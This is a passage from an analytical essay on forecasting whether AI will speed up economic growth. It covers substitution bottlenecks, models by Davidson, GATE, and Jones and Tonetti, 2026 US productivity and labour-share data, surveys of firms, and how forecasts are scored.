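If a 1 per cent rise in a company's algorithmic efficiency raises later progress by 0.4 per cent directly and by another 0.4 per cent through more capable AI, the total is 0.8. Because this is below one, progress would fade if the number of chips stayed fixed. In the new formula, the software loop contributes 0.4/(1 − 0.4) = 0.67.

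Suppose that 1 per cent more capability raises revenue by 0.25 per cent, and the company spends a fixed share of revenue on chips. If capability rises in proportion to both training computation and algorithmic efficiency, the training loop adds 0.25. If 1 per cent more research chips raises progress by 0.4 per cent, the research loop adds 0.25 × 0.4/0.6 = 0.17. Together with the software loop, these add up to 1.08, so progress accelerates, although neither the software nor the money would be enough to accelerate it alone.

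A company can use this version sooner than it could use a model of world output, because it knows its own revenue and spending. But the formula needs five more elasticities than one for the software loop alone, and nobody has measured them well. Cunningham and colleagues focus their estimate on the software loop, partly for simplicity and partly because the larger economic loops are slower.

The effect of capability on revenue would also weaken as the company's revenue approached the limit set by world output. The company-level loop could therefore look explosive for several years and then slow to the pace of the wider economy.

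### Where the disagreement comes from

| | Davidson's framework (2023) | GATE (2025) | Network model (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Follows assumed trends | Chosen by a planner | Jumps once, then takes a fixed share |
| Automation | Rises with effective computation | Rises with computation for training and running | Chosen by the forecaster |
| Main result | Years from 20 to 100 per cent automation | Best investment path and resulting growth | Whether growth is superexponential |
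| Weakest point | Size of the gap | Investment far above real levels | Sudden jump in automation |

The same technology can produce different growth rates depending on how much the economy invests. According to a technical note from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), full automation makes very fast growth possible but does not determine how fast the economy grows. Suppose machines can do all work, two dollars of machines produce one dollar of output a year, and 10 per cent of the machines wear out each year. If the economy invests 25 per cent of its output, it grows by 2.5 per cent a year, and if it invests 80 per cent, it grows by 30 per cent. GATE's planner would choose a very high investment rate, but households and governments might not.

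Different assumptions about the speed of automation explain most of the remaining gap between these models' forecasts and those of the sceptics. Potlogea and Ho contrast their results with those of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to US output over ten years. In Davidson's formula, automating 2 per cent of tasks raises output by between 2 and 6 per cent. Someone who expects so little automation could accept most of the equations in all three models and still forecast almost no change in growth. Data on which tasks companies have handed over to AI could settle that disagreement, but arguing about whether the equations allow explosive growth will not.

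The three models' agreement that rapid growth is possible is also weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. All three assume that AI can substitute for people in a growing range of tasks and that the AI workforce can expand like other capital. Davidson helped create two of them, and GATE's developers at Epoch AI had earlier programmed the simulation for his 2023 report.

A forecaster can find which assumption produces a result by replacing the assumptions with real data, one at a time. In GATE, the first to replace should be the planner's investment, using the $800 billion that cloud companies are investing in 2026 and the roughly $1 trillion forecast for 2027. If growth were still explosive, the result would come from the assumed technology. If not, the forecast would depend on spending that nobody has planned.

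## Allowing for bottlenecks and delays

The models of the whole economy all need a value for how well plentiful AI work can substitute for scarce work of other kinds. If it is a poor substitute, AI can grow explosively while the economy barely speeds up. Experiments, chip factories, grid connections and tasks that only people can do can all hold back growth in this way.

### The substitution formula

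Economists usually describe such limits with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- Y is output.
- x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of two inputs, or of the work done on two groups of tasks.
- a₁ and a₂ are weights that add up to 1.
- σ is the elasticity of substitution. "Constant" means that it stays the same however much of each input the economy uses.

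As with AI labour and computing power in research, the scarcer input limits output if σ is below one.

With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, output is the harmonic mean of the two inputs, 2/(1/x₁ + 1/x₂). If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Raising only the first input to 10 raises output to 1.82, and raising it to 100 raises output to 1.98. Output stays below 2 however much the first input grows.

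The same formula with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 gives Amdahl's law from computer science. If a tenth of the working time cannot be sped up, the whole job can get at most ten times faster, as in the earlier example of a training process that AI could only partly improve.

In general, if tasks that make up a share s of costs become unlimited and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)). Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use this to ask what infinitely productive software would do for the US economy, and then infinitely productive cognitive work. The last column extends the calculation to nearly all work:

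| σ | Where the value comes from | Software (2% of GDP) | Cognitive work (33%) | Nearly all work (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti | 1% more output | 1.2-fold | 2.7-fold |
| 0.5 | Harmonic mean | 2% more output | 1.5-fold | 10-fold |
| 0.61 | GATE | 3% more output | 1.9-fold | 35-fold |
| 0.67 | Davidson's 2023 framework | 4% more output | 2.3-fold | 100-fold |

In these figures, the displaced workers stay idle. If labour were the only input and σ were 0.5, moving the displaced third of workers to the remaining tasks would raise output from 1.5 to 2.25 times its old level. Part of the apparent bottleneck may therefore be the time people take to change jobs.

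### Weak links in past growth

Jones and Tonetti call tasks "weak links" when σ is below one, because the scarcest task then limits total output. Their best evidence is the share of US business income that goes to owners of computers and related equipment. It peaked at about 4.3 per cent around 2000 and has since fallen to 3 per cent, even though computing power grew enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

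They then estimate how much automation contributed to growth between 1950 and 2023. A company switches a task to a machine when the machine becomes as cheap as the worker, so the switch itself saves almost nothing. The gain came later, because machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they did. If companies had kept using machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950, the economy would have lost 87 per cent of its growth in total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra workers and equipment do not explain.

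That estimate depends on a measurement the economists themselves call heroic. They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge when each was automated. By this measure, companies automated 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. If the true rate was half as high, the minimum advantage of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, leaving little support for the claim that automation drove most growth.

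For the future, Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which automation helps produce new ideas, and new ideas lead to more automation. In one version, machines improve as they have across private business. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry:

| | Private business | Computer industry |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' advantage over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
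| Growth in income per person at the start | 2% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% in 2075 | Nearly 10% in 2040 |
| If AI can eventually do every task | Explosion after 2100 | Infinite income before 2060 |
| If people must always do 3% of tasks | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% | Growth eventually falls towards 0.5% |

In the first version, income per person in 2060 is only 13 per cent higher than if growth had stayed constant. The second version begins with growth at about twice the historical US rate, so it describes an economy where growth has already sped up.

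The results have also changed between drafts. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) cites an earlier version in which output was 19 per cent above trend after 40 years. In a later version, the fastest scenario reached 13 per cent growth by 2040, according to *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by then, mainly because of earlier automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) traces the wider disagreement largely to how seriously each side takes weak links.

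### Bottlenecks in research

Benjamin Jones applies the same formula to research, with ρ as the strength of the bottlenecks. For each field, a forecaster has to measure the share of tasks that AI can do, how much more AI achieves per dollar than people at those tasks, and ρ.

He often sets ρ at −1, which makes σ 0.5. Machines, from computers to microscopes, account for about a third of research spending. If they became infinitely productive, and laboratories moved the money they saved to other tasks, progress would speed up only 2.25-fold. If AI could do only half of the machines' work, the speed-up would be 1.44-fold.

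Taking over human tasks matters much more. If infinitely capable AI took over a quarter of the tasks that researchers now do, progress could be four times as fast, and if it took over 90 per cent, 225 times as fast. To speed up progress tenfold, AI would have to take over a little more than half of the human tasks, however well it did them. If it took over 80 per cent, the same speed-up would require machines to become only about ten times as productive.

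These results concern the immediate change in the pace of research. If later discoveries are harder to make, progress slows again. Faster research in a few fields may also do little for the economy if other industries limit growth, a problem Jones calls a "double bottleneck".

The value of −1 comes from a study of how the abilities of team members combine in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. This evidence about AI is indirect, because a weak co-author and an unautomated task may hold up a project in different ways. Jones suggests experiments that vary the resources for each research task and measure the effect on the final result. Ordinary AI benchmarks can mislead here because they usually average scores across tasks, which can hide a single weakness that would make the whole project fail, as one bad part can make a rocket fail.

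The San Francisco Fed talk *AI in Research & Development* (2026) gives the example of GNoME, an AI system that proposed about ten times as many stable materials as scientists already knew. Finding a promising material is often the start of a project, so a tenfold gain at that stage need not bring ten times as many useful products.

### The race between automation and bottlenecks

The main reply to the weak-links argument is that bottlenecks move. When AI makes most tasks cheap, the remaining human tasks make up more of the total cost, so companies have a stronger reason to automate them. Jones and Tonetti's reconstructed history supports this, because most of the growth they measure came from extending automation to more tasks.

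Davidson, Halperin and their co-authors, who built the four-sector network model, accept that bottlenecks exist. As *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises their result, growth can still become infinite if automation advances fast enough. The required speed depends on how much each newly automated task relieves the rest. Once AI labour is plentiful, people can concentrate on the tasks that remain, and output is limited to

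human labour × (human-only share of tasks)^(−1/(1−σ))

Halving the human-only share raises this ceiling fourfold if σ is 0.5 and 2.7-fold if σ is 0.3. Growth can accelerate only if the ceiling rises faster than new ideas become harder to find.

Tadepalli turns this into a test for AI research:

rate at which the human-only share shrinks / (1 − σ) > growth rate of research effort

Both rates are continuous. Research staff at leading AI companies have grown at a rate of about 0.86 a year, which is a 2.4-fold increase each year. The human-only share must therefore shrink by at least 28 per cent a year if σ is 0.61, 45 per cent if σ is 0.3, and 58 per cent if there is no substitution.

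No one can observe that share directly, so Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates 60 per cent of the remaining work. By these estimates, better software alone shrinks the human-only share by about 69 per cent a year, which is enough to pass at all three values of σ.

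The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If long tasks make up as much of the remaining work as Tadepalli's range allows, the share shrinks by only 37 per cent a year. That is still enough if σ is 0.61, but not if it is 0.3. He also assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon, and that research consists of tasks like the 96 in METR's sample. But a short conversation that settles which project to pursue may be harder to automate than a week of coding.

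Tadepalli's other condition, on efficiency, is harder to meet, because his central estimate is only 1.07 times the required rate. When he varied all the inputs, efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of cases, and both conditions held in 49 per cent. He warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion.

For the whole economy, Jones and Tonetti's model gives a similar test. Growth explodes if

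improvement in human productivity + automation rate / (1 − σ) > growth in output

They set human improvement at 0.5 per cent a year, output growth at 3 per cent and σ at 0.3, so the automation rate has to exceed 1.75 per cent a year for growth to become explosive. They estimate the historical rate at 1.7 per cent, and the rate in the computer industry is about 4 per cent. The model best known for predicting slow growth is therefore almost at the threshold for explosive growth, although growth would take many decades to speed up noticeably.

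Automation must also continue at that pace until almost no human tasks remain. If AI can never do 5 per cent of tasks, the human-only share eventually stops shrinking and both tests fail. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes one way to avoid this, in which data from automated tasks helps machines learn others. Growth in that model becomes infinite even when tasks are poor substitutes for one another, but only because more data keeps extending what machines can do. It is an open question whether more data would enable machines to do tasks such as nursing or negotiation.

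### Permanent limits and delays

A permanent bottleneck lowers the maximum output an economy can reach, while a delay only postpones when it gets there. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) makes a similar distinction between tasks that would take a large but finite amount of computing to automate and physical tasks that no amount of computing could automate.

Regulation can cause a delay or a bottleneck. If a law requires three years of trials before hospitals can use an AI system, the benefits arrive three years late. If it requires a doctor to spend one minute checking a diagnosis that used to take ten, doctors can handle at most ten times as many cases as before while the law remains in force.

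The need for retraining usually delays AI's effects. Agrawal and colleagues argue that AI's effect on science depends on how many scientists know how to use it. Suppose AI doubles a trained scientist's output. If 10 per cent of scientists are trained, total output is 10 per cent higher than without AI. If the rest learn over the next decade, output grows by an extra 6 per cent a year until they have all been trained. A forecaster could easily mistake this temporary growth for a feedback loop.

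| Evidence | Permanent bottleneck | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that adopted AI early | Gains level off | Gains stay well ahead of other companies' |
| Cost share of the remaining human tasks | Keeps rising | Rises, then falls as AI takes them over |
| Places with lighter rules or more training | Reach the same ceiling sooner | Pull ahead until others catch up |

Growth figures alone are much less useful than data on individual tasks for judging whether AI faces a lasting bottleneck. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations of private business, growth looks the same for 75 years whether AI eventually does every task or people must always do 3 per cent of them. Task data could show the difference earlier, particularly if AI has stopped improving at some tasks despite heavy investment. Even then, an early adopter's gains may level off only because its suppliers and customers have not adopted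 AI yet.

### Choosing bottlenecks to get the answer

A forecaster who dislikes a result can keep adding plausible bottlenecks until it disappears, and one who wants explosive growth can make the opposite choices. Suppose AI becomes unlimited at 90 per cent of work over 20 years. With σ at 0.67, output rises 100-fold, or 26 per cent a year. Annual growth falls to 12 per cent if σ is 0.5, and to 5 per cent if it is 0.3. Also spreading the change over 40 years, to allow for slow adoption, reduces growth to 2.5 per cent a year.

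The form of the equation can matter as much as σ. Agrawal and colleagues divide science into four stages and multiply their productivities, so a tenfold gain in one stage makes science ten times as productive. If overall productivity were instead the harmonic mean of the four, the same gain would raise it by only 29 per cent.

One safeguard is to choose σ, the list of bottlenecks and the length of each delay before running the model, and to support each choice with a measurement. The forecaster can then remove the bottlenecks one at a time and report how much the forecast changes. Each bottleneck or delay should count only once. For example, an estimate of σ from years when companies were slow to adopt new machines may already include some of the adoption delay.

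The same assumptions should also reproduce past growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's observation that a desk computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US growth stayed near 2 per cent. A model without bottlenecks would have predicted much faster growth. But if Jones and Tonetti's estimate is right, a model that kept the list of human tasks fixed from 1950 would have missed most of the productivity growth that followed.

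## Looking for acceleration in economic data

If AI were accelerating the whole economy, output per hour worked would grow faster each year, a rising share of income would go to the owners of capital, and companies would invest more and more in information technology. Each of these signs can have other causes, but if all three appeared together for several years, they would be hard to explain without automation.

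Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, explain why the signs should appear together. Industrial economies have long had roughly constant growth in output per person and a roughly constant labour share, the part of income that goes to workers. Machines that could do all work would end both. In the simplest case,

Y = AK + BL

where Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers, and A and B are what a unit of each produces. Capital can then grow without more workers. Suppose labour produces 60 units of output and machines 40, and the machines' part doubles every three years:

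| Year | Labour | Machines | Labour share | Growth over the previous three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% | – |
| 3 | 60 | 80 | 43% | 12% a year |
| 6 | 60 | 160 | 27% | 16% a year |
| 9 | 60 | 320 | 16% | 20% a year |

Wages are a less reliable sign of acceleration. Trammell and Korinek find that wages could rise or fall, partly because owners might move capital out of the equipment that makes workers productive and into robots.

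The signs could also appear late. In another of their models, nobody builds robots until capital per worker exceeds a threshold. If capital receives a third of income, this threshold is half the cost of a robot that can replace one worker. Suppose capital per worker is $200,000 and grows by 2 per cent a year, while such a robot costs $4 million. Robots become worthwhile after 116 years if their cost stays the same, but after only 12 if it halves every four years. In both cases the economy grows steadily until then, so ordinary growth today is only weak evidence against a later acceleration.

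### Nordhaus's tests

The best-known attempt to look for these signs is William Nordhaus's *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), which asked whether cheap computing was about to make growth accelerate sharply. His answer depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above one, the economy uses so much more of the cheap input that its share of income rises, and growth speeds up.

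Nordhaus applied six tests to the supply side of the US economy. Four gave the wrong sign. The other two gave the right sign, but at a pace that put the singularity about a century away. The table compares his findings with recent data:

| Expected before a singularity | What Nordhaus found | US data in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | It was slowing | 2.3% a year since 2019, up from 1.5% in the previous business cycle |
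| Capital's share of income approaches 100% | Rising by about half a point a year | Labour share at a record low |
| Capital goods become cheap quickly | Slow falls, except for computers | Memory prices several times higher than in 2025 |
| Capital grows faster than output | Capital was falling slowly relative to output | Investment is growing much faster than output |
| Information technology dominates the capital stock | Rising, but over a century away | Equipment and software lead investment |
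| Wage growth rises | It was slowing | Real hourly pay up 0.7% in a year |

The result of the productivity test would now change sign. The result of the capital test may soon do so too, although a few quarters of high investment have less effect on a capital stock built up over decades. The wage test still fails. The result of the price test looks worse than before because demand for AI has made memory scarce.

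A slow rise in capital's share is weaker evidence against acceleration than it seems. In the substitution formula, the ratio of capital's share to labour's share is proportional to (K/L)^(1−1/σ). Raising capital's share from 40 to 50 per cent takes a 7.6-fold rise in capital per worker if σ is 1.25, and a 2.25-fold rise if σ is 2. The share could move slowly for decades in an economy whose growth would eventually explode. If σ is below one, as Jones and Tonetti's evidence on computers suggests, more capital per worker would reduce capital's share.

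### The latest US figures

US gross domestic product (GDP) grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent after inflation in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The actual increase in the quarter was 1.1 per cent, and the annual rate shows what growth would be if that pace lasted a year.

Quarterly growth is too erratic to establish a trend. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that growth fell from an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2025 to 0.2 per cent in the fourth. A forecasting model cited in *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) had predicted 2.9 per cent for the fourth quarter. Growth was then 2.5 and 2.2 per cent in the first two quarters of 2026. Over the four quarters, the economy grew by about 2.3 per cent,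 close to its usual rate.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, that output per hour rose 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter. It raised this to 2.4 per cent in December. Its revised release, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), puts average growth since late 2019 at 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 2.2 per cent since 1947. Productivity growth has recovered from its slump in the 2010s, but most of the years since 2019 came before AI agents were useful, and growth in the latest year was barely above the average since late 2019.

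The trend a forecaster finds can depend heavily on the sector they choose. In the same year, productivity rose 5.0 per cent in non-financial corporations and fell 0.1 per cent in manufacturing. The corporate figure may partly reflect the surge in profits, because statisticians calculate that sector's output from companies' incomes.

The way statisticians adjust for prices also affects measured growth. BEA initially put third-quarter growth at 3.4 per cent. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that software accounted for much of the upward revision to investment, mainly because BEA had new data on software prices. If the price index falls, the same spending counts as more software. As AI makes programs cheaper to write, errors in this index could lead statisticians to overstate or understate growth by a good deal.

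The smaller a change in growth, the longer it takes to detect. If productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points, an extra half point of growth would take about 23 years to detect at the usual level of statistical confidence, while an extra two points would take less than two years. Productivity figures are therefore strong evidence against explosive growth today, but they cannot rule out a modest effect.

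### What the falling labour share shows

US employee compensation was 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, the International Business Times reported in December 2026. That puts 2026 on course to be the first full year below half since records began in 1929. Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026) uses GDP in its headline. Gross domestic income and GDP should be equal in theory, but they differ slightly because statisticians measure them from different data.

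BLS publishes another measure, which covers only businesses outside farming and includes an estimate of what self-employed people earn from their own work. It was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Mixing the two measures would create a false fall or rise of three percentage points.

Labour's share of US income began to fall long before current AI. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives a BLS figure of 63.9 per cent for early 2000. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) puts the share mostly between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010. More than half of the fall since 2000 had therefore happened before companies could use language models. At the average pace since 2000, about 0.4 percentage points a year, labour's share would take 125 years to reach zero.

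Labour's share has recently fallen faster, losing a full point between the first and third quarters of 2026. Meanwhile, EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026) reports that earnings grew 23 per cent in a year while GDP grew 6 per cent before adjusting for inflation, which implies that profits' share of GDP rose by almost two points. But a shortage of AI chips raises their sellers' profits even if the chips replace no workers. To attribute the fall in labour's share to automation, a forecaster would need to show that it was largest in the industries that use AI most, rather than in those that sell the equipment.

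### Growth from building data centres and from using AI

Building a data centre adds to GDP during construction, whether or not anyone later finds a good use for it. Using AI adds to GDP when people produce more with it. Only the second effect is evidence that AI is raising productivity across the economy.

*美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎* (牛, 2026) reports that US business investment grew at an annual rate of 16.1 per cent in the third quarter, and spending on equipment at 21.8 per cent. If business investment makes up 14 per cent of GDP, it contributed about 2.3 percentage points of the 4.3 per cent GDP growth.

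Not all of this is due to AI. Business investment includes lorries, offices and medical research, and much AI hardware comes from abroad. GDP counts only domestic production, so it subtracts imports, and trade took 3.21 percentage points off growth in the same quarter. BEA's measure of private demand, which grew 5.8 per cent, does not subtract imports, so it is a poor guide to what Americans produced.

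A rough estimate for a whole year avoids some of the noise. US spending on AI data centres could plausibly rise by $300 billion in a year, given that the largest cloud companies are investing about $800 billion worldwide. That increase would equal 0.9 per cent of a $33 trillion economy. If 60 per cent of it were spent on imports, the other $120 billion would go to domestic production and add 0.4 percentage points to growth. The contribution would be 0.5 points if imports took 40 per cent and 0.2 points if they took 80 per cent. Higher memory prices would reduce all three estimates, because paying more for the same equipment does not add to real growth.

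If American customers spent $60 billion more on AI than a year earlier, and each dollar helped them produce two dollars of extra output, the gain would be $120 billion, or another 0.4 percentage points. As a rough check, productivity growth in the latest year was 0.9 points above its average for 2007 to 2019 but only 0.2 points above its average since 1947. If AI's effect were well above 0.9 points, productivity growth in the rest of the economy must have slowed.

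| Source of growth in the year to the third quarter of 2026 | Central estimate | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Building data centres | 0.4 points | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| Using AI | 0.4 points | 0 to 0.9 |
| Everything else | 1.5 points | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| Total | 2.3 points | – |

If the boom ends, construction and the use of AI will affect growth differently. Construction adds to growth only while spending rises, so its contribution would fall to zero if companies kept spending $800 billion a year, and below zero if they spent less. Output gains from using AI remain, and can keep growing on the chips already installed.

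### What executives and programmers report

Company surveys also suggest that AI has had a small effect so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov et al., 2026) surveyed more than 5,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 per cent of their companies used AI, but more than 80 per cent reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

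The executives surveyed expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three years, or just under half a percentage point a year. This is close to the rough estimate above, but executives may not notice small gains and have no reliable way to predict large ones. The survey came out in February 2026, so it doesn't reflect most of this year's progress in AI agents.

Software companies adopted AI early, and its effects on activity there are much larger. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to a September 2026 article from MIT Sloan. Downloads did not increase as much as releases. A forecaster would therefore estimate a much larger gain by measuring code than by measuring finished products or their use.

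Amdahl's law can explain the gap between code and releases. If writing code took 36 per cent of the time needed for a release, and AI made only that part 2.8 times as fast, the time per release would fall from 100 units to 64 + 36/2.8 ≈ 77. Developers could then make 1.3 times as many releases. Another possible explanation is that some of the extra code has little value.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and co-authors, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double, and colleagues later reversed no larger a share of them. This is good evidence that the extra code was not just broken code. But developers with a target to meet can split their work into smaller changes, and a change can work without being useful to a customer. Anthropic's eightfold rise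 in merged code has the same problem.

### Mathematics moves much faster

Mathematics has clearly accelerated. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), by LessWrong writer djbinder, ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems resolved 32 of the 100 most mentioned problems in the six months to early December 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than the total from 1992 to 2025, and the previous record for a single year was four.

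The new pace equals 64 problems a year, or 16 times the old record. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, so the gains are not limited to one easy kind of result.

This count cannot show whether progress is exponential, because the list is finite. At the same pace, the remaining 68 problems would run out in about 13 months, and the rate would then fall to zero even if AI kept improving. Extending the list to 1,000 problems would help, as would measuring how long new problems stay open.

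Mathematics has few of the obstacles that slow other work. Computers can check many proofs, and research needs no laboratory, customers or regulatory approval. Mathematics illustrates the distinction that Cunningham and colleagues draw between narrow and broad capabilities. It is also a very small part of the economy. If mathematical research made up 0.01 per cent of the economy and the elasticity of substitution, σ, were 0.5, making it infinitely productive would raise output by only about 0.01 per cent at first. New theorems may eventually improve other technologies, but that could take decades to affect GDP.

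### Why the totals have hardly moved

Slow adoption probably explains much of the gap between these fields and the wider economy. Most of the companies in Yotzov and co-authors' survey used AI, but if an executive uses it for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week, doubling their speed during those hours would raise their total output by less than 4 per cent. Companies may also lose output at first while staff learn new systems and reorganise their work.

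Researchers could test this explanation by recording how many hours each employee uses AI and for which tasks, then comparing output before and after. Counting the companies that use AI is a poor test. As with other delays, heavy users should already be well ahead if slow adoption is the cause. The strongest evidence would come from companies that introduce AI to randomly chosen offices first, because companies that choose to adopt early are often more productive anyway.

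Unmeasured benefits to consumers are real but too small to hide explosive growth. GDP includes almost none of the value people get from a free chatbot. If 200 million Americans each gain $20 a month in benefits they don't pay for, the total is $48 billion a year, or 0.15 per cent of GDP. These benefits could hide five percentage points of growth only if they rose by more than $8,000 for each of those people in a single year. Researchers can measure such benefits by offering people money to give up AI for a month and seeing how much they accept. Repeating the experiment every year would show how quickly the benefits are growing.

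Bottlenecks are the explanation that best fits the software evidence, since coding has sped up much more than releases. To test for them, researchers need to track work through every stage, including the time finished code waits for review. If review is the bottleneck, adding reviewers should increase releases sharply, while more AI coding should have little effect. If releases rise but sales do not, the bottleneck is more likely to be customers' limited time or money.

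AI may also have only small effects in most jobs. Small effects are hard to believe in programming or mathematics, but most people work in neither, and a tool that solves famous problems may do little for a nurse or a builder. This explanation would gain support if companies that had used AI heavily for several years, with enough reviewers and trained staff, still sold no more per worker than similar companies that had not.

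Slow adoption and bottlenecks together explain the present evidence better than small effects alone, because AI's gains are large at particular tasks but smaller in finished products. This does not mean that large gains will follow, because the remaining stages of work may be hard to automate.

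## Scoring forecasts and choosing what to watch

A forecaster who thinks slow adoption explains today's productivity figures should be able to predict those figures for 2028. A checkable prediction names a quantity, the organisation that will publish it, a date and a probability. Cunningham and colleagues quote Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who gave a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 there will be an AI system that "could autonomously build its own successor". That prediction would be hard to check, because if no company lets a system try, people will disagree about whether it could.

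### From a growth rate to a dated forecast

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) shows how to turn a growth rate into a date. OpenAI's model o1, released in December 2024, had a time horizon of 39 minutes at 50 per cent reliability. A working month is about 167 hours, which is eight doublings longer. If the horizon doubles every 218 days, it reaches a month 4.8 years after o1's release, in late 2029.

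An error in the growth rate changes the forecast date more than an error in the starting point. If o1's true horizon was half as long as estimated, the date moves seven months later. If the doubling time is 131 days, as it has been since 2023, the date moves almost two years earlier.

A forecast also needs a range. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest 50 per cent horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, compared with about 5 for a model released two and a half months earlier. But the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test has few very long tasks. The old trend would have given about 6.4 hours, which is within that interval, so the result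 was consistent with both no acceleration and a great deal of it. A forecaster should choose a measure that will still work on the date being forecast.

The Brier score is a common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no forecasts. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), so lower scores are better. A forecast of 20 per cent scores 0.04 if the event does not happen and 0.64 if it does. When forecasters predict quantities, about 60 per cent of results should fall between their 20th and 80th percentiles.

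A detailed scenario can be scored by comparing its pace with that of real events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) did this in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* for *AI 2027*, their April 2025 scenario of very rapid AI development. They first put progress on measurable quantities at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to 75 per cent. At 65 per cent, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The score also depends on how the predictions are combined, since averaging them individually instead of by category gave 75 per cent even before the revision.

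The most useful questions to watch are those on which forecasters disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives median forecasts of 92 gigawatts of large data centres in 2030 from experts, 86 from superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting contests) and 83 from the public. These forecasts are so close that the outcome will barely show which group is more accurate. The groups differ much more on when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent reliability. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median dates of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. The length of task that AI can complete at that reliability reached three hours in April 2026. If it doubles every seven months, it will pass eight hours in about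 February 2027, before all three dates.

### Who was too slow and who was too fast

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

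| Forecast | Who made it | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | Todd | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | Most forecasters | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
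| Largest AI company's annualised revenue | *AI 2027* | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts were higher than most, but by September 2026 AI had almost reached the 97 per cent he predicted for FrontierMath in 2030. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment.

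AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks "the loudest public predictions about AI". Of the first five to be graded, only one came true. The other four, including a prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, expected too much too soon. Predictions often become famous because they are bold, so they are a poor guide to how well the average forecaster does. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the events of 2025 about as well as people who expected it later.

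### Feedback loop or steady trend

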